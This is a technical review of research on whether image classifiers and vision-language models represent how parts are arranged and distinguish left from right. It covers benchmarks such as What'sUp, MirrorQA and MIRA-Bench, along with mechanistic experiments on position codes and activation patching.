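Burgert and colleagues used photographs to defend networks over their use of texture, but the same photographs gave less favourable results for arrangement. When they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. With a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up the parts themselves, it kept 28%. We would expect this pattern from a network that recognises parts but makes little use of how they fit together, much as Baker and colleagues had proposed.

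However, people kept 76% of their accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled, and nobody doubts that people represent how parts are arranged. Recognising a shuffled picture therefore shows only that the parts of that picture were enough to identify the object. ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%, so even the dependence on intact parts was partly due to training.

In a better test, the answer depends on how the parts are arranged, and Doshi and colleagues built one from visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one layout and a different animal in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. A diffusion model makes the pieces by estimating, at every step, which noise to remove to make the first layout look more like a wolf and the second more like an elephant. It then rearranges the second estimate into the order of the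 first layout and combines the two, so that the final picture fits both descriptions.

Doshi and colleagues made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal and counted a pair as correct only if the model named both animals. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right. As in the paired flip test, a model that could not detect the difference within a pair would never get the pair right. Here, that would be a model that registered which pieces were present but not where they were.

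| Model | How it learned | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captioned pictures | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | captioned pictures | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures alone | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 16.7% |
| BagNets (three sizes) | category labels | 1.4–5.5% |

The best models did almost as well as the people who took the same test, so the claim that networks lack any representation of arrangement is false in general. It is still fair for BagNets and nearly right for ResNet-50. ImageNet accuracy would not have revealed this difference between models. SigLIP and the label-trained transformer are the same type and size and have similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the label-trained transformer solved 17.

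Training on repainted pictures greatly increased the preference for shape over texture but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Such a network seems to have learned to ignore texture without learning much more about how the parts fit together.

A model could use local clues at the seams, where two neighbouring pieces happen to form an ear or a tusk. The BagNets' windows reach across the seams, so their low scores rule out the smallest clues of this kind. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention inside DINOv2, a vision transformer. When each patch in the middle layers could draw only on patches at most two steps away, about half the width of a puzzle piece, the anagram score collapsed. Blocking those nearby patches but not the distant ones made almost no difference. DINOv2 was therefore combining information from widely separated parts of the image, mainly in its middle layers.

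Comparisons of the models' features fit this account. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of wolves made of different pieces. Past the midpoint, the two wolves had more similar features, and by the last layer sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, the pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features throughout.

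It is less clear which part of training produces this ability. Captions are not necessary, since DINOv2 has the ability and was trained without them. SigLIP was trained with captions and the label-trained transformer was not, but they also learned from different pictures, so we can't attribute the gap between them to language alone. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of an image classifier shifted its answers from texture towards shape on pictures where the two conflicted. However, this result is about the model's preference for shape over texture, and the experiments with repainted pictures show that this preference can change without any change in how a model handles arrangement.

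A model could also get every anagram pair right while treating each arrangement and its mirror image as the same, because a mirrored wolf is still labelled a wolf. Ordinary training even encourages this. Jo and Bengio, for example, followed common practice by flipping CIFAR-10 pictures left to right during training and keeping the labels. Reflection also preserves lengths and angles exactly, but the test doesn't require a model to represent them accurately, since a wolf with slightly longer legs is still a wolf.

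### Silhouettes and vision-language models

SigLIP is a common encoder in VLMs, so many of them probably receive usable information about arrangement, but they may not use it in their answers. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 VLMs on naming objects in full-colour pictures and then in plain silhouettes. One of its collections has 1,160 Pokémon, fictional creatures that often differ only in a horn or a tail.

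| Pokémon named correctly | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.4% | 3.1% |

Baranwal and colleagues describe a severe and universal collapse, which they call a "Texture Bias Cliff", and attribute it to the models' architecture because open models of 1 to 26 billion parameters all did badly. Their results are more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost no accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the exact Pokémon from its silhouette more than half the time. The open models named few Pokémon even in colour, so their low silhouette scores may partly reflect not knowing the names. Results on everyday objects also varied by collection. The average accuracy of sixteen open models fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on a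 set of ImageNet categories, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a set of objects with thin parts.

Some of the drops are hard to interpret because an answer counted only if it matched the expected name exactly. "Dog" would be marked wrong where the label was a breed, and a silhouette makes the more general word more likely. The silhouettes were also at most 200 pixels across, and Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that low resolution may explain some of the errors. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may score differently.

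A model can score well on silhouettes without using the overall shape, because a distinctive part, such as an elephant's trunk, can be enough to identify the object. Such a part was enough for VGG-19 even when Baker and colleagues rearranged the pieces of the outline. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 53% shows that it can use contours without colour or texture, but not that it used the whole shape.

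## Can a vision-language model tell left from right?

A model can name an animal without distinguishing the image from its mirror image, but it needs that distinction to answer questions about left and right. The correct answer also depends on the point of view. Viewer-centred left is left from the viewer's position. Subject-centred left is the left side of the person or animal shown, which is on the viewer's right if the subject faces the camera. Two small VLMs from 2025 answer about nine in ten viewer-centred questions correctly, but do little better than guessing on subject-centred ones.

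### A mug on, under, left of and right of a table

Older tests of spatial language usually mixed several skills in one question. To answer whether there are men to the left of the person with the umbrella, a model has to find the umbrella, its holder and the other men before it can judge left and right. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, avoided this by photographing household objects in sets of four. One set shows a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right, all photographed from a fixed tripod. The model gets one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition, and has to pick the correct one. The collection, called What'sUp, has 820 photographs.

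Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models. Most were forerunners of today's VLMs and score how well a caption matches a picture. Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers counted correct pairs and sets. A pair is correct only if the model picks the right caption for both of two opposite photographs, such as left and right or on and under. A set is correct only if the model picks the right caption for all four photographs. These are the results for the photographs with tables and chairs.

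| | Single photographs | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| XVLM 16M | 50.7% | 31.1% | 1.9% |
| BLIP2-ITM | 44.9% | 24.3% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

CLIP beats random guessing on single photographs but does much worse on pairs. This happens when a model prefers one or two captions whatever the picture shows, as Kamath and colleagues observed in some of their models. BLIP-VQA got 44.2% of pairs right but only 1.9% of sets. Each set contains two pairs, so it must have got exactly one pair right in about 85% of the sets. The table doesn't show which pair, but the on/under pair seems more likely, since left and right have generally been the hardest relations for such models. People got all of a sample of 100 photographs right.

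Kamath and colleagues also found little sign of a general concept of position in CLIP's image vectors. They took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the vector for a mug under the table and added the vector for a bowl under the table. If "on" and "under" differed in the same way for every object, the result should have been closest to the vector for a bowl on the table. That happened in 9% of cases, compared with 61% in a matching test with colours.

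The captions used in training may explain much of this. In LAION-2B, a widely used collection of captioned pictures from the web, the phrase "to the left of" describes a position in about five captions per million, and some writers mean the viewer's left while others mean the subject's. CLIP also learns by matching each picture to its own caption among thousands of others, which rarely include two that differ only in "left" and "right". Kamath and colleagues therefore suggest that a model can do well in this training while ignoring the spatial relation.

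Newer encoders of this type still have the problem. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, gave ten of them a What'sUp photograph, its mirror image and a caption, and checked which image each encoder matched more closely to the caption. One encoder preferred the correct image 63.1% of the time, but it preferred the same image 62.1% of the time when the caption gave the opposite side, so it was mostly favouring unmirrored photographs. With such preferences subtracted, the ten encoders scored between 47.1% and 51.0%, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' image vectors could still identify the side with 77% to 99% accuracy, so the vectors contain the information even though comparing them with captions does not reveal it.

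A VLM does not rely on that comparison, because its language model receives the vectors of the individual patches. Small VLMs from 2025 do very well on the same What'sUp photographs. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B was right about both the photograph and its mirror image for 203 of the 206 left-right photographs with tables and chairs, and InternVL3-2B for 196. Each pair here is a photograph and its reflection, while the pairs in the table are two photographs of a moved object, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But that difference can't explain so large an improvement since 2023, and the 2023 scores don't show what current VLMs can do with two objects in plain view.

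### Right about the picture and about its mirror image

Everyday photographs are harder. Cui and colleagues also used 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, a general vision benchmark, each with two possible answers. They asked each question about both the original picture and its mirror image. We can work out from their counts how many pairs the model got right both times, gave the same answer to both times, or got wrong both times.

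| | Original right | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 48.6% | 46.0% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 63.7% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 85.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 87.5% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 89.8% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B have similar ordinary accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B is right about both a picture and its reflection for only 186 questions, compared with 244 for InternVL3-2B. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B is wrong, it often gives the same answer to both images. InternVL3-2B more often changes its answer when the picture is mirrored but gets both images wrong, so it detects the difference between them but swaps "left" and "right".

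Confusing the two objects could cause that second kind of error. If a model is asked where the cup is relative to the plate but reports where the plate is relative to the cup, it will be wrong about both images. Cui and colleagues found that in most of the remaining errors, the models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. This suggests that the models sometimes lose track of which object is which, although trouble finding the objects could also explain it. InternVL3-2B scored 95% on pairs from the uncluttered What'sUp photographs, compared with 64% here, which also supports this interpretation. It can use "left" and "right" correctly but doesn't do so reliably in ordinary scenes.

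Qwen2.5-VL-3B's main problem is that it answers "left" too often. It gives that answer to 71.0% of the original questions, though that answer is correct for only 47.8%. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that the model correctly answered 176 of the 183 questions whose answer was "left", but only 104 of the 200 whose answer was "right", which is barely better than chance.

A simple calculation shows how the habit raises the ordinary score. Suppose a model can tell the side in 48.6% of the photographs and answers "left" for the rest. "Left" is correct for about 47.8% of the remaining photographs, which adds nearly 25 points. The total is 73%, almost exactly what Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored. The real model doesn't follow this rule exactly, since it was wrong about both images for 21 questions, but most of the gap between its two scores can come from answering "left" when it can't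 tell the side. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's horizontal position code, 99.2% of the model's answers became "left".

The preference may be partly for the letter A rather than the word "left". In the original order of the options, "left" was always option A. Ties between the two options, about 6% of this model's answers across all the experiments, also counted as A. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often the model answers "left" in each order.

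*Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a different preference for the left. When shown two pictures joined side by side, open models consistently described the object on the left first. A model fine-tuned on Arabic, which people read from right to left, did the same, and the paper concludes that reading direction is not the main cause. That evidence is limited, because fine-tuning may not remove a bias learned in earlier training. Describing the left-hand object first is not an error, and a model that does so could still answer every question about sides correctly.

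A test with mirrored copies fully reveals a model's habit of answering "left" only if it scores each picture together with its copy, as a paired flip test does. *DSI-Bench* (2025) applies a version of this to video. It groups four variants of each clip, made by flipping it in space and time, and requires at least three correct answers. On questions about whether something moves left or right, a model that always gives the same answer is correct for only two of the four, so it fails.

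Scores from tests with more than one spatial task can't replace a measure of whether a model can tell left from right. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used computer-made pictures to avoid testing models on photographs from their training data, and reports scores near zero for the best model on several tasks. But the benchmark includes movement and rotation as well as position, so those scores don't show that the models fail to tell left from right in a still picture.

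### Whose left?

Suppose a man faces the camera and a bottle stands towards the right edge of the photograph. The bottle is to the viewer's right but to the man's left. Relative to someone looking from behind the camera, he is rotated half a turn about a vertical axis, not mirrored. To describe the bottle's position from his point of view, a model needs to work out which way he faces and then assign left and right accordingly.

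Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) included questions of this kind in *3DSRBench*, a benchmark of 2,772 hand-written questions. They worried that models could exploit regularities such as drivers sitting on the left side of a car or people holding tools in their right hands. So they added a mirrored copy of each photograph and reversed the answer where necessary. For example, an elephant logo on the left side of a truck moves to its right side. An answer also counted only if the model gave it under every ordering of the options.

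These questions belong to a category that also covers which side of an object faces the camera and what is in front of the object. People scored 97.7% on the whole category, while GPT-4o scored 21.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32.2%. A guesser who picks an answer at random but keeps to it when the options change order would score 41.7%. A model can score lower than that only if it changes its answer with the order of the options or picks the wrong answer more often than chance. Using the viewer's left instead of the subject's could cause those wrong picks, but these totals cannot show how often it did.

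One example from Ma and colleagues shows why a sensible explanation is weak evidence of understanding. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before answering was asked whether a bottle was to a man's left or right. It located the man, identified that he faced the viewer, projected a line out from his chest and compared the bottle's position with that line. These are the right steps, but the model still gave the wrong side.

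*MirrorQA* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that deals only with the sides of bodies. It has 5,549 questions about people and animals, such as which eye a woman has open or which paw a wolf is raising. The name refers to the error of giving the side as the viewer sees it; the pictures are not mirrored and need not contain a mirror. Questions about people have two answer choices, while those about the legs of four-legged animals have four, such as left front and right rear. Liu and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer from common knowledge, such as which wrist has a watch on it, and kept left and right answers about equally common.

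| | MirrorQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 99.28% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Llava-v1.6-7B) | 65.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5–61% |
| GPT-5 | 49–52% |
| Ten open models, not fine-tuned | 41.9–48.1% |
| Random choice | 42.46% |

The range for GPT-5 and Gemini covers prompts with zero to three worked examples. Both models appear clearly better than random choice, but the random-choice score of 42.46% is too low a baseline for judging whether a model knows left from right. A model that can tell front legs from rear legs but guesses the side would get half of both the four-option and two-option questions right, for a score of 50%, which is about what GPT-5 scores.

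The samples for these two models were also small. Liu and colleagues report 500 questions, but their breakdown by body part fits a sample of exactly 200, with 128 questions about people. If so, GPT-5's improvement from 49% to 52% amounts to six questions. Gemini, with three examples, got 57% of the questions about people right, where guessing would get 50%, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the questions about animals.

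GPT-5 and Gemini did much worse when an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right under every ordering of the options. With three examples, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 52% to 34% and Gemini's from 61% to 44%. Reordering the options does not change the image, so some of the original correct answers must have depended on where an option stood in the list.

Untuned models that do well on viewer-centred questions lose nearly all of that advantage on MirrorQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 90.1% on the CV-Bench questions and 45.3% on MirrorQA, and InternVL3-8B scored 93.2% and 43.6%. Their CV-Bench scores show that both can use the words "left" and "right", at least for the layout of a picture. MirrorQA adds a change of viewpoint, but it also requires a model to recognise a particular ear or hoof, so the change of viewpoint does not explain the whole drop.

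Liu and colleagues sorted the errors of two models by hand and attributed slightly more than half to confusing the viewer's left and right with the subject's. They attributed about a third to mistaking one body part for another, and most of the rest to something blocking the view. The first category is hard to identify because, with only two options, a wrong guess looks the same as a reversed answer. Comparing accuracy on people who face the camera with accuracy on people who face away would be more informative. A model that always uses the viewer's side should fail on the first group and succeed on the second, while a model that guesses should do equally badly on both.

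Fine-tuning on 3,880 of the questions helped only some models. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Llava-v1.6-7B rose from 46.7% to 65.4% and mPLUG-Owl3-7B from 41.9% to 59.4%, while the other eight small models ended between 48% and 52%. Some of them had learned little, as the scores for human body parts show when split by the correct answer.

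| After fine-tuning | Right when the answer is "left" | Right when the answer is "right" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 10.7% | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8% | 7.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.9% | 77.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.1% | 36.2% | 55.1% |
| Llava-v1.6-7B | 60.3% | 75.1% | 67.7% |

InstructBLIP mostly answers "right" and Janus-Pro mostly answers "left", and on average both do about as well as guessing. The order of the options was fixed, as in CV-Bench, so a preference for A or B could produce the same figures. Training does not necessarily remove this bias. Janus-Pro's accuracy on questions whose answer was "right" fell from 39% to 7% after fine-tuning.

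Llava-v1.6-7B learned something about people's left and right, since it scored above 50% on both sides. Its scores on four-legged animals look less like the result of a general rule. It was correct on 94% of left front legs and 70% of right rear legs, but only 23% of right front legs and 24% of left rear legs. Someone who understood left and right on an animal's body should not find the right front leg so much harder than the left. Asking the fine-tuned model to reason step by step reduced its overall score from 65.4% to 55.0%, though Liu and colleagues do not describe any such reasoning in its training.

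In medicine, confusing the two points of view can do serious harm. Liu and colleagues give the example of a fracture assigned to the wrong side of a patient's body. Doctors usually view a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the patient's left appears on the right of the picture. A model can also name the heart's side without looking at the scan, because the heart usually lies towards the left of the chest. A mirrored scan would expose this shortcut, because the heart would appear on the unexpected side. MirrorQA has no medical scans, and we can't tell from its scores how often models get the side wrong in practice.

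### Mirrors inside the scene

A mirror in a photographed room poses a different problem from a mirrored photograph, because it makes real objects appear in the wrong place. A flat mirror reverses the direction perpendicular to its surface, so a chair behind the camera can appear to stand beyond the wall. To locate the chair, a model has to recognise the reflection and undo that reversal.

*When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MIRA-Bench, which has 14,140 questions about 1,011 images of scenes with mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces. The tasks include matching an object to its reflection, working out the real positions of things seen in a mirror, and choosing the next step towards an object. In the main test, the models also received a depth map, which records how far away each point appears to be, and an outline of every reflective surface,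 so failure to notice a surface should not explain their errors.

| | All tasks | Match object and reflection | Infer real position | Choose next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, without depth maps | 85.0% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.1% | 48.4% | 16.8% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.7% | 39.3% | 22.3% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 42.7% | 17.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.4% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 9.8% |
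| Random guessing | 14.1% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |

The scores for inferring real positions look worse than they would for a plain left-right question, because an answer can cover the horizontal, vertical and depth directions and must be right about all of them. A model that was right 56% of the time in each of three directions, independently, would score about 18%, close to GPT-5.4's result. The column therefore doesn't show how often the models confuse left and right. People still scored 79.3% under the same rule.

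Three of the four models in the table did worse than random guessing when choosing the next step. That could happen if they made the systematic error of treating a reflection as the object itself and moving toward the mirror, but the test does not establish that they did.

The depth maps can also mislead. A depth sensor may record the distance light travels to the mirror and on to the reflected object, so the object seems to lie behind the surface. Yin and colleagues found that adding the maps lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on collision-risk questions from 52.6% to 36.0%. People's overall accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.7% with the maps. Qwen3.5-9B's overall score stayed between 29.6% and 31.3% with or without depth maps and mirror outlines, so the extra input does not account for most of its errors.

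Newer models have improved on some of these tasks but not on others. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2026, chose the right next step 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On inferring real positions, it scored 16.8%, slightly below the older model's 19.1%. Yin and colleagues asked for only a brief explanation and limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or word pieces, so models that benefit from longer reasoning might do better if allowed to write more.

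## Where in the model does the sense of left and right come from?

Small VLMs from 2025 answer most viewer-centred questions correctly, so they must have some way to distinguish a photograph from its mirror image. The information could come from the content of the patches, since a shoe or a line of handwriting looks different in a mirror. It could also come from the position code that the vision encoder attaches to each patch, or from the numbering and order of the patches in the language model, which receives each row from left to right. Mirroring a photograph changes all three at once, so a paired flip test cannot separate them. Researchers have therefore edited each one separately inside the model and recorded how the answers changed.

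### How a position code distinguishes two sides

The original vision transformer numbered its patches in a single sequence, row by row. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried separate position codes for rows and columns, and suspected the choice mattered little for a network that works on patches rather than pixels. Among current encoders, InternVL3's adds a learned vector for each place in the grid, Qwen2.5-VL's uses a rotary code, and Qwen3-VL's uses both.

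A rotary code acts on attention. Each patch has a query vector and a key vector, and the query of one patch and the key of another give a score that controls how much information passes between them. The code turns both vectors by angles proportional to the patches' column numbers, and does the same for rows in other components. For one pair of components, the score becomes

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(mθ) + (q₂k₁ − q₁k₂) sin(mθ),

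where m is the number of columns from the querying patch rightwards to the other patch, and θ is a fixed angle. Mirroring the column numbers changes m to −m, which leaves the cosine term alone and reverses the sine term. With q = (1, 0), k = (0, 1) and mθ = 30°, a patch on the right scores −0.5 and one equally far to the left scores +0.5, so attention favours the left.

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) derives a matching result for whole relations, in which the vectors for "left" and "right" contain the same terms, except that the sin(mθ) terms have opposite signs. Encoders can also learn such a preference for one side without a rotary code. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small models on one-dimensional scenes with one or two objects, and the models learned left and right well enough to handle new pairs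 of objects. Interactions between the models' position codes and the content of the patches made attention rise or fall steadily across the picture, and removing that slope made the models worse at telling left from right.

### Removing the code

*Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) tested whether full-sized VLMs need the position code by setting every column number in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zero. Accuracy on the What'sUp photographs with tables and chairs fell from 79.4% to 23.0%, while accuracy on questions about objects' attributes fell only from 90.8% to 89.1%. Setting the row and column numbers to zero in the language model instead left What'sUp accuracy at 82.1%.

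The paper reports that losing the column numbers damages left-right answers far more than up-down ones, but its overall score suggests that up-down answers also got much worse. Half of these photographs test "on" and "under", where the unedited model scored about 92%. The edited model scored 23.0% overall, so its accuracy on that half must have fallen to 46% or lower. Cui and colleagues found a clearer difference when they removed the column code on CV-Bench and scored only which option letter the model rated highest. In three models, left-right accuracy fell to between 48.0% and 50.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while up-down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points.

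The language model's numbering of image patches matters more in some VLMs. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, giving every patch the first number in the sequence left What'sUp accuracy at 97% or more, but reduced accuracy on two-object questions about everyday photographs from 79.3% to 30.2%. Giving every patch the last number reduced What'sUp accuracy to zero, which is far below chance, so this edit must have done more than hide left and right. The questions about everyday photographs cover several relations, so the drop in accuracy on them does not show how much left-right information was lost either.

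Removing a code shows that the model needs it, but not that the code sets the direction of the answer. The model might need column numbers just to find the objects.

### Mirroring the code and nothing else

To test whether the model takes left and right from the patches' column numbers, Cui and colleagues took the original photograph from each flipped pair, left every pixel in place and gave each patch the column number it would have in the mirror image. In a grid W patches wide, column w became W − 1 − w, so with 32 columns, column 5 became 26. If the photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate and the model now puts the cup on the right, changing the column numbers was enough to reverse its answer.

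| | Mirrored column code gives the flipped-image answer | Unedited model gives it anyway | Mirrored numbering in the language model changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 84.3% | 19.8% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.5% | 46.0% | 0.5% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly for both the photograph and its mirror image. With the encoder's position code intact, the column's highest value was 2.8%, when InternVL3-2B processed the image in several tiles. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 87.5% is less informative than the other figures in its column, because this model often answers "left" whatever the picture shows.

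The reverse edit gives a similar result. Cui and colleagues mirrored the pixels but let each piece of the picture keep its original column number. The answer then moved away from the flipped-image answer on 91.4% of questions for Qwen3-VL-4B, 84.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 76.0% for InternVL3-2B. These models mostly followed the column numbers rather than the orientation of the content. In another test, the edited models read no single printed words correctly, but about a third of their readings began with the word's last letters in reverse order, compared with 3–4% for an unrelated word.

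As Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the architecture makes some effect likely. Apart from its position code, a vision transformer treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so renumbering the patches has nearly the same effect as moving them. The experiment measures the size of the effect on the answers and locates it within the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 4 of the encoder's 32 layers let every patch attend to every other; the rest restrict attention to small windows. Mirroring the code in those four layers changed 95.4% of the answers, the same share as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the last layer alone changed 72.5%, while mirroring it in all 28 windowed layers changed only 6.7%.

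The evidence that the language model is not a source of the sense of left and right is good but not conclusive. Mirroring its column numbers changed few answers in Qwen2.5-VL, but this is a weak test because the edit turns the vectors by at most 0.0062 radians (about a third of a degree). In InternVL3-2B, the vectors turned by an average of 0.32 radians (18 degrees), and few answers changed there either. Reversing the order of the patches while each kept its number changed 2.3–2.9% of the answers in the Qwen2.5-VL models, no more than a vertical reordering did.

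However, after Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column code, mirroring both the language model's numbering and order changed about 30% of the few answers that were still correct. In InternVL3-2B, mirroring the numbering alone changed 20.5% of them. The language model may therefore have a weak left-right signal that normally has little influence. One possible reason, from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), is that the image vectors are so large that they outweigh the language model's own position signal.

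### How much of the effect is disruption?

When a question has only two options, any edit that changes the answer produces the opposite side, so some of the agreement in the table could come from confusing the model. Cui and colleagues tested this by shifting the column numbers by half the width of the grid instead of mirroring them. Among answers that were right for both the photograph and its mirror image, the shift changed 77.6–84.0%, nearly as many as the 83.3–95.4% changed by mirroring the column numbers.

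The shift also swaps the order of a cup and a plate on opposite sides of the image, so it is not a neutral comparison. With 32 columns, for example, it moves column 5 to 21 and column 26 to 10. Random reorderings of the columns are more useful because some reverse the order of the two objects and others keep it. Depending on the model, reorderings that reversed the order changed the answer 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than those that kept it. But those that kept it still changed 16.6% to 43.5% of answers, and a model that used only the objects' order would not have changed any of these.

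More oddly, the half-width shift changed 82.6% of InternVL3-2B's answers when it reversed the order of the objects, but 96.8% when it kept the order. This would happen if the model reported which half of the picture an object is in without comparing its position with the other object's, because the shift moves every object to the other half. Disruption could also produce this pattern, and Cui and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

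The What'sUp questions have four options, so a disrupted model can also answer "on" or "under". The mirror switched 72.1–94.9% of the left-right answers to the opposite side. In the Qwen models, when random reorderings changed an answer, the new answer was the opposite side only 3–39% of the time. Picking at random among the other three options would give 33%. So the mirror usually reversed the direction in these models rather than just disrupting them. The half-width shift again had much the same effect.

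The edit also reduced counting accuracy by 15.6 and 18.3 points in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, although mirroring the actual photographs did not affect counting. All the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may rely on the code more or less than these do.

### From the patches to the words

Researchers use activation patching to trace how the encoder's output influences the language model's answer. They copy internal values from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied values from a run on a mirrored image into a run on the original and measured what share of the difference between the two runs the copied values reproduced. For example, if the probability of "left" is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the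 mirror image and 0.3 after copying, the share is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75%.

Copying the values for the image patches had a strong effect in the early layers that faded in later ones, while the effect of copying the values for the text started weak and grew. Copying the values for only the words that name the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Kang and colleagues concluded that the model stores each object's location in the word for that object and then reasons with the words.

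They called this location signal a spatial ID. To extract it, they placed an object such as a dog in each of the 16 cells of a 4 by 4 grid and recorded the model's internal vector for the word "dog". Subtracting the average over all 16 cells removes what the vectors share, mostly information about dogs, and leaves what depends on the location. They then averaged the results for each cell over many objects. Adding the wrong spatial ID to the vector for an object's word reversed which side the model considered more likely in about 64% of cases (the median over 11 models), compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. In their analysis, a linear function of the position code explains most of the variation in the IDs. This agrees with Cui and colleagues' results, since a mirrored position code should then produce mirrored spatial IDs.

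The location signal extends beyond the patches that show the objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of two coloured squares. It swapped the vectors for the left and right strips of one picture with those from a second picture, in which the squares had changed places, and compared the effect with that of swapping the squares' patches alone. The paper concluded that the encoder spreads information about order over the background too. This may also explain a result in *Reading Images Like Texts*, where replacing one object's image vectors with the other's reduced the probability of the correct answer only from 0.909 to 0.858. That paper infers that one object's vectors are enough to place it relative to the other, but the model could also have used the background.

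A model's representation of a word can contain an object's location many layers before that location affects the answer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked ten VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quarter of a picture an object was in, and shifted the representation of the object's word towards a different quarter. In the first few layers, this had almost no effect. In the middle layers, it moved the answer to the new quarter more often than a random shift did, by 32.5 percentage points in Janus-Pro-7B and 8.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

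When the prompt told the models to think step by step, the effect nearly vanished in eight of the ten. Wang and Xu describe this as reasoning in text blocking the route to the answer. But they measured the preferred option letter immediately after the prompt, before a model told to reason would give one. When they repeated the measurement in three models just before the actual answer letter, the push did raise the score of the new quarter. The location signal could therefore still influence the answer after the reasoning.

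### Scores that cancel direction

CLIP and similar encoders give the clearest evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use. They are poor at distinguishing left from right when matching images with captions, but a classifier trained on their image vectors can tell the two apart. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scoring method can lose this left-right information.

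Suppose a score compares the words of a caption with image patches but ignores word order. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" contain the same words, so they get the same score for every picture. Adding the distances between patches to the score doesn't help, because the cup is as far from the plate as the plate is from the cup. Li and colleagues prove that further training of the encoder cannot break such ties.

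Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's score with a signed difference in position. Their method finds the patches that best match each object's word, averages the horizontal positions in each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the cup is centred at 0.2 of the picture's width and the plate at 0.7, the difference is −0.5, so the cup is on the left. On left-right questions with two options, CLIP's score was right 49.6% of the time and the new method 90.5%, using the same encoder without further training. When they paired each caption with an unrelated picture, the new method fell to 49.0%, so its accuracy did not come from the wording of the captions.

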